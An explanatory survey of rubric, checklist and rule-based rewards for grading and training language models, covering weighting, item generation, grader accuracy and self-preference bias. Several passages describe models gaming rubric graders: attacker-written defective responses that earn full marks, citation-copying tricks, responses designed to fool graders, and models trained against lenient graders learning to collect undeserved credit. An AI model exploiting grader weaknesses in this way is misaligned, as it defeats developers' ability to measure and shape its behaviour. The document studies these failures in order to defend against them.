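# Rubric, checklist and rule-based rewards: grading narrow items and weighting them separately

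## Scoring a response in parts and combining the scores

Rubric-based scoring grades a language model's response by checking it against narrow statements, such as "the response contains an apology", and combining the separate results by a fixed rule. Developers use the scores to measure how good a model is, and also as the reward that a model is trained to increase. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric to educational measurement, where written criteria replace a teacher's unspoken sense of what makes a good essay.

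Interest in rubrics as a training signal grew because some requests, such as those for medical advice, have no automatic test. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer, so developers can train a model directly on whether it passes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes rubrics as a source of nearly checkable criteria for requests that lack such a test, and dates their rise in training to late 2024 and 2025.

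### Graders, rewards and reward models

A grader is a language model instructed to judge a text. It receives the user's question, one or more responses and directions for judging, and it returns a yes or no, a number, or a choice between two responses. Lambert reproduces an influential early set of directions from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. They list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then require a single verdict of A, B or a tie. They don't specify how to choose when one response is more accurate and the other more detailed. Graders are attractive because they cost less than human judges. Lambert puts one human judgment at a dollar or more and one from a language model at under a cent.

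Reinforcement learning uses such verdicts to change a model's behaviour. The model being trained writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring system scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced one common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt. GRPO makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

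In the classic version of this process, the number comes from a reward model, a model trained to predict how good people would find a response. Its training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The standard design gives each response a score r and treats the gap between two scores as a prediction about which response a person would choose:

P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

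Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A gap of two points corresponds to an 88% chance that the higher-scoring response wins. Only the gaps matter, because adding a hundred to every score wouldn't change any prediction.

### What a single rating leaves out

If a reward model gives one response 3.1 and another 1.4, a developer can see which scored higher and by how much, but not whether the difference came from accuracy, politeness or length. This matters because reward models trained on preferences tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out.

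A grader that gives one overall rating, called a holistic score, can also explain its rating in writing, but there are reasons not to rely too heavily on the number. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from the same grader, with some randomness turned on. At least one in five ratings differed from the grader's most frequent score, and good and bad responses often tied. Turning the randomness off, which Lambert calls a common trick, would hide most of the variation between runs but would not obviously reduce the ties.

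The explanation may not account for the rating either. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) tests this by having a grader rate a response on several stated criteria and also give an overall verdict. A regression measures how much of the variation in the verdicts the criterion ratings explain. They explained from 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 74% for GPT-4o-mini, both old models by now. The paper attributes the rest to implicit bias, though some of it could be noise, which a regression cannot explain either. In both cases, a reader could not have worked out the verdict from the criterion ratings.

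*JudgeProfile* (2026) estimates the priorities behind a grader's overall choices. For each grader, it fitted the weights that best predicted the overall choice from that grader's judgments on individual attributes. The predictions were right about 82% of the time. Each grader's weights were very stable, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99 when estimated from separate halves of the data, but different graders' weights correlated at only 0.61 on average. The disagreement remained when every grader's weights were fitted to the same attribute judgments. These weights describe behaviour and need not correspond to any step inside the model. Still, anyone who trains on a grader's overall verdict in effect adopts priorities they did not choose, and switching graders may change those priorities.

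### Items, weights and aggregation

Rubric-based scoring tries to bring those priorities into the open. An item is one narrow statement or question about a response that a grader answers. Its score s is usually 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it does not. A weight w says how much the item counts, and is negative where the item describes a fault. The list of items, usually with their weights, is the rubric. Aggregation is the rule that turns the answers and weights into one score. In most schemes that rule is some version of a weighted sum:

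R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (sum of the positive weights)

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general form as the numerator alone. Gunjal and colleagues add the division to put prompts with long and short rubrics on a common scale. They divide by the sum of all the weights, because they phrase faults as merits ("avoids misinformation") and so need no negative weights. When some weights are negative, dividing by the sum of the positive ones gives a response with every merit and no faults a score of exactly 1, while a response with faults and few merits can score below zero. The division never changes which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher.

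The formula is for explicit aggregation, in which the grader answers each item separately and the answers are then combined arithmetically. Gunjal and colleagues also tried implicit aggregation, in which the grader sees the whole rubric, with a label for each item's importance, and produces one overall score. This avoids tuning the weights by hand, but it again leaves the grader to decide how to trade the items off against each other.

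Rubrics differ in how finely they divide a response. Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- A holistic rubric produces one overall judgment with no division at all. They regard it as a forerunner of rubric-based evaluation more than a full case of it.
- An analytic rubric rates a handful of broad qualities, each on a scale. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), for example, a grader rates five dimensions from 1 to 10 and a fixed weighted sum combines them, with fairness counting for 0.15.
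- An atomic rubric consists of yes/no statements, so that the grader decides whether something is so and never how much.

A yes/no question is not necessarily narrow. Lambert includes a rubric for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. One item checks that the response contains exactly five distinct artifacts, which any grader can settle by counting. Another checks for engaging language that stimulates curiosity. Two careful readers could easily disagree about that, and a yes/no answer hides how close the decision was.

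### An example: ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets

A user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. The rubric has four items, and a grader has scored two responses, X and Y, on each.

| Item | First weights | Second weights | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Says ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 6 | 4 | yes | no |
| B. Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | 3 | 4 | no | yes |
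| C. Asks which tablet the user takes | 1 | 2 | no | yes |
| D. Contains a false claim | −4 | −4 | no | no |
| **Score** | | | **0.6, then 0.4** | **0.4, then 0.6** |

The items have some medical support. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* advises anyone on medicines for high blood pressure to tell their doctor before starting ibuprofen. *Comparative effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) on blood pressure*, a study of patients with high blood pressure, associated ibuprofen with a systolic pressure 3 mmHg higher than naproxen, a similar painkiller. For this class of painkillers as a whole, the rise was 6 mmHg in patients on beta blockers and 3 mmHg in patients on two other common types of tablet, which is a reason to ask which blood pressure medicine the user takes. However, *The Effects of Pain and Analgesic Medications on Blood Pressure* cites a pooled analysis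 in which ibuprofen's own effect was negligible, so item A says "can raise" rather than "raises". Whoever writes an item has to settle such points, because the grader checks only whether the response makes the statement.

The first weights of the positive items add up to 10. X meets only A and scores 6/10 = 0.6, while Y meets B and C and scores (3 + 1)/10 = 0.4. Suppose a clinic cares less about the explanation and more about getting patients to a pharmacist, so it changes the weights of A, B and C to 4, 4 and 2. X now scores 0.4 and Y scores 0.6, so their order reverses without anyone regrading an item. Y scores higher than X whenever B and C together outweigh A.

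In training, the flip would change what the model learns. If X and Y made up a whole GRPO group, the average score would be 0.5 under either set of weights, but the first set would push the model towards explaining the risk and the second towards referring the user elsewhere.

Under the first weights, a response that meets A, B and C but also contains a false claim scores (6 + 3 + 1 − 4)/10 = 0.6, the same as X, which is incomplete but true. Making up for a failure by satisfying other items is called compensation. A weighted sum always allows it unless the designer adds a gate, which is a requirement whose failure cancels credit earned elsewhere.

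Such reversals also occur in real scores. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) compared Korean essays by students and by four language models on sixteen criteria grouped into three dimensions. The rubric gives these dimensions 40, 10 and 50 points. Weighting them equally instead swapped the order of two of the models, Solar and Llama 3.1, but all four models stayed ahead of the students under every weighting the study tried. This is roughly what one would expect, because the two models' scores were close and the gaps between the models and the students were wide.

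### The case for separating judgments from weights

Advocates of these schemes expect them to make grading easier. Judging whether a text contains an apology is simpler than judging how well it complies with a long policy on unsafe requests, and Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that language models were more accurate on such specific questions. Their observation comes from their own work at OpenAI, on models that are now old. The advantage does not hold for every task. Chen and colleagues, who generally favor rubrics, cite a 2026 study by Zhang in which, on tasks that demand completeness, graders that used a detailed rubric to make one overall judgment outperformed those that scored item by item. A grader that looks at one item at a time can miss a gap in the response as a whole.

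Rubric rewards are also meant to produce scores that people can inspect. Shan and Shao call the usual single reward opaque and list interpretability first among the motives for using rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues likewise promise interpretable supervision that a machine can apply to each new response. In the ibuprofen case, anyone can see that Y lost the first comparison because it never mentioned the risk. But correct judgments on individual items can still add up to a poor verdict on the whole response, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes failures of rubric rewards to recombining the criteria rather than to splitting them. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results from implicit aggregation, the less transparent of their two methods. They describe fixed weighted sums as offering more control but sometimes being brittle.

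The most distinctive claimed advantage is that people can change priorities without new grading. *JudgeProfile* contrasts reweighting, which sets the weights directly, with training a grader further or putting a rubric in its instructions, which may only shift its overall verdicts. For a stored set of graded responses, changing priorities only requires recalculating the combined scores, provided the new priorities concern items already on the list. If brevity isn't on the list, a clinic that decides to reward it needs to add an item and grade the responses again. Changing an item's weight from 6 to 4 also doesn't affect a model already trained with the old weights until someone trains it again, on new responses that a grader has to score.

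## Where the items come from

A rubric gives no weight to a quality it omits, so whoever writes the items sets some of the priorities before anyone assigns weights. Training often uses thousands of prompts, each with its own items, so developers usually have a language model, called the generator, write them. Chen and colleagues sort rubrics by whether their items are based on the task itself, the observed behaviour of models, or outside knowledge such as professional standards.

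### What the generator sees

Items can come from a written behaviour policy, which sets out how a model should handle a kind of request, for instance that a refusal should include a brief apology and not judge the user. People split the policy into statements that a grader can check one at a time, as Mu and colleagues did at OpenAI. One short list applies to every request of that kind, so people can write and review it by hand. However, it cannot include the facts that the answer to a particular question should contain.

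When the generator has only the user's instruction, the simplest approach is to have it list the instruction's requirements as yes/no questions. The museum curator's item about exactly five artifacts could come directly from the request. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a more demanding version, in which the generator first works out what the user wants, what a competent reader would expect without being told, and how a response could fail while still looking relevant. It then labels each item as a hard rule, which every acceptable response must meet, or a principle, which a response can meet to a degree.

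A reference answer supplies facts that the question lacks. Gunjal and colleagues gave the generator a question and a reference answer, and told it to write 7 to 20 items. Each item was a single sentence with a weight and a label: essential, important, optional or pitfall. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items. Some items go beyond the reference answer. For a question about boric acid, the reference answer is a single sentence saying that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. One item repeats this, and the other six draw on the question or the generator's own knowledge. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses web research instead of a reference answer. A model searches over several rounds for facts, constraints and common mistakes, then condenses them into yes/no items.

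Experts can also write the items. For *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) collected rubrics from annotators for everyday prompts and from experts for science and mathematics problems. The everyday rubrics averaged 10.4 items, and the expert rubrics averaged 18.0.

Finally, the generator can compare better and worse responses and write items for what separates them. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, showed the generator responses from models of four sizes and had it list every way a response could fail. Comparison can miss qualities that the responses share. In the ibuprofen example, neither X nor Y contained a false claim, so a generator that looked only for differences between them could write items A, B and C, but nothing would prompt it to write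 D. *QUBRIC* (2026) partly addresses this by also writing items for content that both responses share, assuming that it is probably essential.

### Properties that conflict

Most methods aim for roughly the same four properties:

- **Atomic:** an item checks one requirement.
- **Objective:** careful graders would agree on the answer.
- **Self-contained:** the item states any facts needed to grade it.
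- **Comprehensive:** the list as a whole covers most of what matters.

It is hard to have all four. One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, for a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, has an item requiring the response to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. The item is self-contained, because a grader with no medical knowledge can look for the number. But it also fails a response that recommends a different safe dose, and if the reference answer is wrong, it rewards the mistake. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* keeps an item only if substantively different good responses could meet it, which favours looser wording and leaves more to the grader's judgment.

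Atomic items can overlap, too. The same rubric has one item for applying the dose formula and another for showing the multiplication, so a single line of arithmetic earns credit twice.

In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, models trained on checklists sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added the same item to every checklist, covering both whether the response addresses the request directly and whether its tone fits. This item makes the checklists more comprehensive, but it is not very objective, and it is not atomic because it combines two criteria.

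An item can also count in the wrong direction. In two of Gunjal and colleagues' sample rubrics, the pitfall item has a weight of −1. The item in the bicarbonate rubric describes a bad response, one that does not mention the risks of overcorrection, but the item in the boric acid rubric describes a good response, one that avoids a false assumption. A grader that applies both literally will penalise the good response. In their own weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues gave pitfalls a positive weight, which would instead reward the failure to mention risks.

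### Two experiments on generated items

Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists written from the instruction alone with checklists written after the generator was given sample responses. They used instructions from InFoBench, a benchmark of requests with several constraints. The researchers scored the checklists for 50 easy instructions by hand, and GPT-4o scored the checklists for all 500 instructions.

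| | By hand, instruction only | By hand, with responses | GPT-4o, instruction only | GPT-4o, with responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Follows from the instruction | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Preferred overall (%) | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

Overall, both sets of scores favour the checklists based on responses, and training on those checklists gave better results on two of three benchmarks. The paper calls the trends consistent, but GPT-4o rated these checklists less comprehensive and almost equal in atomicity. The evidence that sample responses make a checklist more complete therefore comes from 50 easy instructions.

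Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics by using them to train models on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, and testing the models on 1,000 other prompts. Models scored 32.0% when trained with rubrics generated without reference answers, 35.9% with rubrics generated from reference answers, and 34.8% with the physicians' own rubrics. They call the last two results comparable, which seems fair given the 1.1-point gap. This is still a good result for the generated rubrics, because the test also used physicians' items and so might have favoured the physicians' rubrics.

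A better generator partly made up for the lack of reference answers. Without them, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a result of 34.2%, compared with 31.1% to 32.7% for rubrics from five other models. All of these generators are old, and current ones may need reference answers less.

In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, human-written rubrics beat o3-mini's on seven of nine measures. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares responses with those of a fixed reference model, training on human rubrics gave a win rate of 46.4%, compared with 39.5% for o3-mini's. After a correction for length, the win rates were 28.0% and 28.2%, so longer responses may account for the advantage on that test.

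### Items from preference labels

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) produces rubrics at scale from existing preference data. Its generator receives a prompt, the responses and the preference label. It writes hard rules for what the prompt explicitly requires and principles for the more general qualities that explain the preference. The same model then judges the responses using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the judgment doesn't match the label. *CDRRM* (2026) applies a similar filter.

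This check is only as reliable as the labels. For the science and medical questions, Liu and colleagues had other reward models rank the responses, so the filter favours rubrics that match those models' rankings. A rubric can also reproduce a correct label for the wrong reason.

Liu and colleagues trained one model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to choose between responses using them. The pair chose correctly 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 57.7% for the same base model without this training. In one case, the user asked for a character description of fewer than two paragraphs. Two other graders chose a response that broke the limit, while the new system listed the limit as a hard rule and chose correctly.

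The gain of 12.4 points combines the effects of better items and a better-trained grader. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later compared items from several generators using one grader, GPT-4.1-mini. The grader was about 68% accurate with items from the OpenRubrics generator and 70% accurate with items that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote without special training. The OpenRubrics generator is a small model, but the result suggests that much of its original advantage came from the grader.

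### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang and colleagues' own method, RubricArmor, looks for what a rubric misses before a model can exploit it. For a question about the capital of France, a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks from a rubric that checks only the city. The method searches for such responses and repairs the rubric:

1. An attacker model writes a response that should satisfy every item but has a serious defect.
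2. The grader confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate model confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands only if the bad response now fails an item and a reviewing model finds that the other valid items have survived.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

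Across nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics ranked the better response higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same generator wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and to 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate defects. The improvement came mostly from better items rather than more of them, since the average rubric on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, grew only from 4.4 items to 4.7.

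Stronger generators may benefit less. On JudgeBench, the method added 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, whose first attempts already reached 85.4%. When Yang and colleagues trained three small models, RubricArmor beat every rival on 13 of 15 measures, by at most 1.6 points. They acknowledge that mistakes by the model that confirms defects can end up in the rubric.

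### Items that change during training

Rezaei and colleagues add items during training, based on the model's actual responses, whereas an attacker can only guess what the model will do. For each prompt, they take eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. A generator lists differences that the existing items do not cover and turns them into new items with weights. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight items to the human-written rubric before the model's next update.

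They motivate this with a bound on the harm that missing items can do. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of yes/no items, of which the rubric contains only some, with the right weights. Let g be the average direction in which training changes the model. Then

‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ C × (sum of the absolute weights of the missing items)

where C depends on how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing item with its true weight lowers the bound. The result offers no such assurance about an irrelevant item or a badly chosen weight, and here a language model chooses both.

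Adding the new items to the human rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%, or from 28.0% to 30.4% after correcting for length. Writing the new items from single responses instead of pairs gave 48.1% before the correction. Scores on a fixed set of human-written expert rubrics also rose, from 39.2% to 41.5%, so the model did not just get better at satisfying the new items.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) revises items while training a model to write long research reports. Before training, a generator turns web search results into items that stay throughout. At each training step, it reads the model's latest responses and adds positive items for useful new findings and negative items for tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. The method drops any added item on which all the responses score the same, and keeps a limited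 number with the widest spread of scores. In GRPO, an item with identical scores across the group has no effect anyway. But the method can drop an important requirement just because the model currently meets it, and later lapses then go unpenalised until the generator writes the item again.

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. This gain is the effect of the whole training stage, so it does not show how much revising the items contributed.

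Mei and colleagues have the trained model write the rubrics for its own next round of training. The first round improved the model's reasoning but made it worse at research tasks, and later rounds recovered the loss. After three rounds, it scored higher on three reasoning tests than a model trained on rubrics written by GPT-5, but it had been trained on three times as much reinforcement learning data.

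### Testing items on sample responses

Telling a generator to write good items may achieve little. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a generator to write items that were valid, separated good responses from bad and gave stable results across graders. Accuracy on 750 response pairs rose only from 48.1% to 48.4%. They then tested candidate items on six responses of varying quality, with two graders. Selecting items only for how well they separated the responses and how well the graders agreed gave 49.0% accuracy, but 17.8% of the selected revisions were invalid. Removing invalid candidates first gave 49.9%. These differences are small, and chance could explain much of them. The share of invalid revisions is more informative because it shows that an item can separate responses consistently without reflecting what the task requires.

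The same researchers tested whether a generator recovers more of the items experts wrote if it first divides quality into broad dimensions and then splits those into items. This tree method recovered 57.4% of the experts' items, against 52.2% for a flat list. But repeated runs of the flat method averaged 56.8%, so the tree method had almost no advantage over them. When a second model judged the matches, the tree method led the repeated runs by 2.8 points.

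The full method, ARTS-Hybrid, combines the tree with both kinds of selection. It had the highest accuracy on five of six sets of response pairs. Rubrics written from the query alone did worse than no rubric on three of the six sets. On JudgeBench, they lowered the grader's accuracy from 63.1% to 58.6%. As a training reward, though, ARTS-Hybrid's rubrics raised a small model's HealthBench score by less than a point.

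## How a language model grades a single item

To grade an item, software puts the user's request, the response and the item into a standard set of instructions, sends them to the grader, and turns the reply into a number. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ask the grader for a short explanation of each item, followed by true or false. An item with several parts counts as met only if the response meets all of them. But if an item introduces examples with words like "such as" or "including", the response doesn't need every example. Changing "names stomach bleeding and kidney damage" to "names risks such as stomach bleeding and kidney damage" would therefore make an item easier to pass.

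For an item that describes a fault, the grader reports whether the fault is present, not whether the response is good. In the ibuprofen example, a response without false claims should get "false" on item D, so the formula subtracts nothing.

Sometimes a response doesn't give the grader enough information to judge an item. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading tool that allows the answer "cannot assess" and lets the developer choose what happens next. One option is to skip the item, which removes its weight from both the sum and the divisor. This can change a score a lot. Under the first ibuprofen weights, Y's score would rise from 0.4 to 1 if the grader declined to assess item A, because Y meets both remaining positive items.

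### Verdicts, probabilities, ratings and programs

A yes/no verdict is the simplest result, but a response that clearly meets an item and one that barely does both score 1.

A probability can tell them apart. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a probability for each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. A developer can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

s = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

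When the score comes from the model's probabilities, a borderline response might get 0.55 instead of 1, but not every provider offers access to those probabilities. The method also works better with a grader that answers immediately than with one that reasons in writing first, because the written reasoning usually determines the answer before the grader gives its verdict.

Some newer graders produce only probabilities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from 2026. The test used 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a response and an item. On yes/no items about students' chemistry answers, Jev agreed with the human labels 81.0% of the time and the language models 76.1% to 79.2%. On items about medical chatbot replies, Jev agreed 77.1% of the time and the language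 models 70.4% to 79.6%. Jev graded the whole test for about six cents, while the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much.

Jev's probabilities were also calibrated on the yes/no items. About 80% of the items it rated 80% likely to hold did hold. A developer could accept its confident answers and send the rest to a language model. But when Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Combining the two kinds of grader raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even when the researchers chose the cut-off with hindsight.

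A rating from 0 to 100 allows for partial success. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate the scale with a request for a vegan meat substitute and an explanation that is both factual and funny. On the item about factual detail, a response full of facts gets 100 even though its humour fails, and a funny response with no facts gets 0. The item is not fully separated from other qualities, because the instructions first ask the grader to consider directness and tone, and only at the end tell it to ignore everything except the item.

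Ratings often cluster at a few values. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier work in which graders kept choosing 3 on a five-point scale and returned whole numbers even when asked for decimals. Viswanathan and colleagues collect 25 ratings of each item, with randomness turned up, and average them. For example, fifteen ratings of 75 and ten of 100 average to 85, a value the grader might never choose in a single rating. Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove a mistake that the grader makes every time.

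Collecting more ratings per item also takes longer. On a machine with eight H100 processors, grading the training data took 92 hours with 25 ratings per item and 40 hours with 5. Models trained on the 5-rating scores did about as well on two benchmarks, but their gains were less consistent on FollowBench, which tests instructions with increasing numbers of constraints.

### What code can check

Language models are poor at counting letters and similar tasks, so Viswanathan and colleagues also use programs to check some items. For each item, a language model decides whether a short Python function could check it exactly. For "Does the generated text contain any Arabic?", the model can write a function that looks for Arabic characters. For an item about including two mid-term exams and a final exam, it should leave the check to the grader, because a response could describe the exams in many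 ways. They advise the model to decline to write code 95% of the time.

A program gives the same answer every time, but it may check the wrong thing. In one case, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and a response was gibberish in several languages. The program passed it, while the grader gave it 0. Viswanathan and colleagues average the two results, counting a pass as 100, so an item with these scores would get 50. Averaging reduces the effect of a bad program, but it also reduces the effect of a good one, so a response that breaks a word limit still gets half the grader's score.

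Using programs alongside the grader had mixed effects on training. A model already trained to follow instructions satisfied every constraint in 75.3% of FollowBench requests when trained with both methods, compared with 73.8% without the programs and 73.6% without the grader. For a model without that earlier training, leaving out the programs raised the figure from 51.7% to 55.3%.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, extend code checks to values that a response can express in different ways. They trained a model to answer questions about images. For an item about the time on a clock, the procedure is:

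1. A language model finds the time stated in the response.
2. Code compares it with the correct time, which the language model never sees.

If the language model could see the correct time, it might copy that time instead of reading the response. Yu and colleagues also hide the image, because the model could use it to work out the answer and then credit a response that never gave one. They forbid items in which the model makes the judgment and the code only checks whether it answered "true".

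They tested these precautions on ordinary responses and on ones they had designed to be bad. The last three columns give the percentage of undeserved passes.

| Setting | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Designed to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code check, answers and image hidden | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Nothing hidden | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
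| No code check | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Removing the code check seems to do no harm on ordinary responses. The check helps only on bad ones, so a developer who tested graders on typical responses would miss its benefit.

Scores from code can also cluster. If a program measures how closely a transcription matches the original text, a response with one mistake and a response with ten may both score above 0.9. Yu and colleagues therefore stretch each item's scores within a group of responses. If every response scores above a set threshold, they spread the scores between 0.5 and 1, so 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This gives training a clearer signal, but a trivial difference can count for half the item's weight.

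### One item at a time or the whole list

If each item is graded in its own call, a rubric with 18 items needs 18 calls per response, and each call repeats the conversation and the response. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods and found that the cost rises much less than the number of calls. Providers often charge less for repeated text, and the *Autorubric* software takes advantage of this.

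The usual argument for grading each item in a separate call is that it avoids the halo effect, known from studies of human raters, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. In a rubric, these errors would do more harm than the same number of unrelated mistakes, because they push many items in the same direction, while unrelated mistakes partly cancel in the weighted sum.

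So far, studies have measured only small differences between grading items separately and grading them all in one call. Mahmoud and colleagues, who normally grade the whole rubric in one call, found that grading medical items separately changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 points. Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions with both methods. These comparisons measure overall agreement, so they could miss a halo effect that raises some scores and lowers others. But based on these results, a developer on a limited budget has little reason to avoid grading the whole list at once.

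### How often graders are right

Before training any models, Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible graders with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The graders and the panel all graded responses from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The panel's majority vote served as the correct grade. A false pass is an item that the grader credited but the panel rejected, and a false failure is the reverse.

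| Grader | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False passes, medical | False passes, science | False failures, medical | False failures, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
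| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The three percentages for each subject add up to 100, so the errors are shares of all verdicts. False passes would be a higher percentage if counted only among the items that should fail. Graders that agree with the panel about equally often can make different kinds of errors. On medical items, GPT-5-mini agrees with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B but gives more false passes. Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors are almost all false passes.

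Agreement with a panel of models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Each panel member agreed with the other two about 95% to 97% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 labels per subject, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights passes and failures equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B did as well, scoring 80.2 and 80.1 in the two subjects, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Mahmoud and colleagues say the panel's scores are in the range of agreement between human graders reported for two professional benchmarks, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the items themselves.

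Graders may also not have been given the conventions that people used. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch) reports that Gemini 3 Flash matched teaching assistants' marks on college chemistry answers 78.0% of the time without examples and 80.7% when given five marked answers. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model, had reached 86.8% in earlier work after training on marks from the same course.

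### Why false passes matter more in training

When a developer only measures a model, a false pass and a false failure distort the score equally if the items have equal weight. When the score is used as a reward, the errors also change the model's behaviour. According to Yu and colleagues, errors add noise to a fixed evaluation, but any systematic error becomes an incentive in training.

Suppose a response to the ibuprofen question warns vaguely that painkillers "may not suit everyone with blood pressure problems". The warning doesn't meet item A, but a lenient grader might pass it. The response would then score 0.6, the same as X. Training would make such warnings more common, and each would earn the same undeserved credit. By contrast, a false failure tends to correct itself, because if the grader rejects one good way of stating the risk, the model can still earn the credit by stating it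 another way.

This asymmetry has limits. An item has no effect when every response in a GRPO group gets the same score on it, so false passes do harm only when some responses in the group get them and others don't. And if a grader rejects every good way of meeting an item, the model may never learn to meet it. Still, Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier work in which false passes often did more harm than false failures, and when Mahmoud and colleagues later trained models against GPT-4o-mini, the models increasingly earned credit that the panel rejected.

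When an item describes a fault, such as making a false claim, a grader that wrongly answers "no" gives the response undeserved credit, even though the mistake looks like caution.

### Graders that favour their own family

Making items objective doesn't stop a grader from favouring its own responses. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve models as graders on items that code can check, so the correct answers were known. It measured the share of failed items that each grader wrongly passed, then divided the share for the grader's own responses by the share for responses from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

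On IFEval, a set of formatting instructions such as "no commas", eleven graders had ratios above 1, but the effect was statistically significant for only two. The evidence was stronger on LiveCodeBench, where the graders judged whether a program would pass particular tests. Eight of the twelve ratios were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. Graders also favoured other models from their own family.

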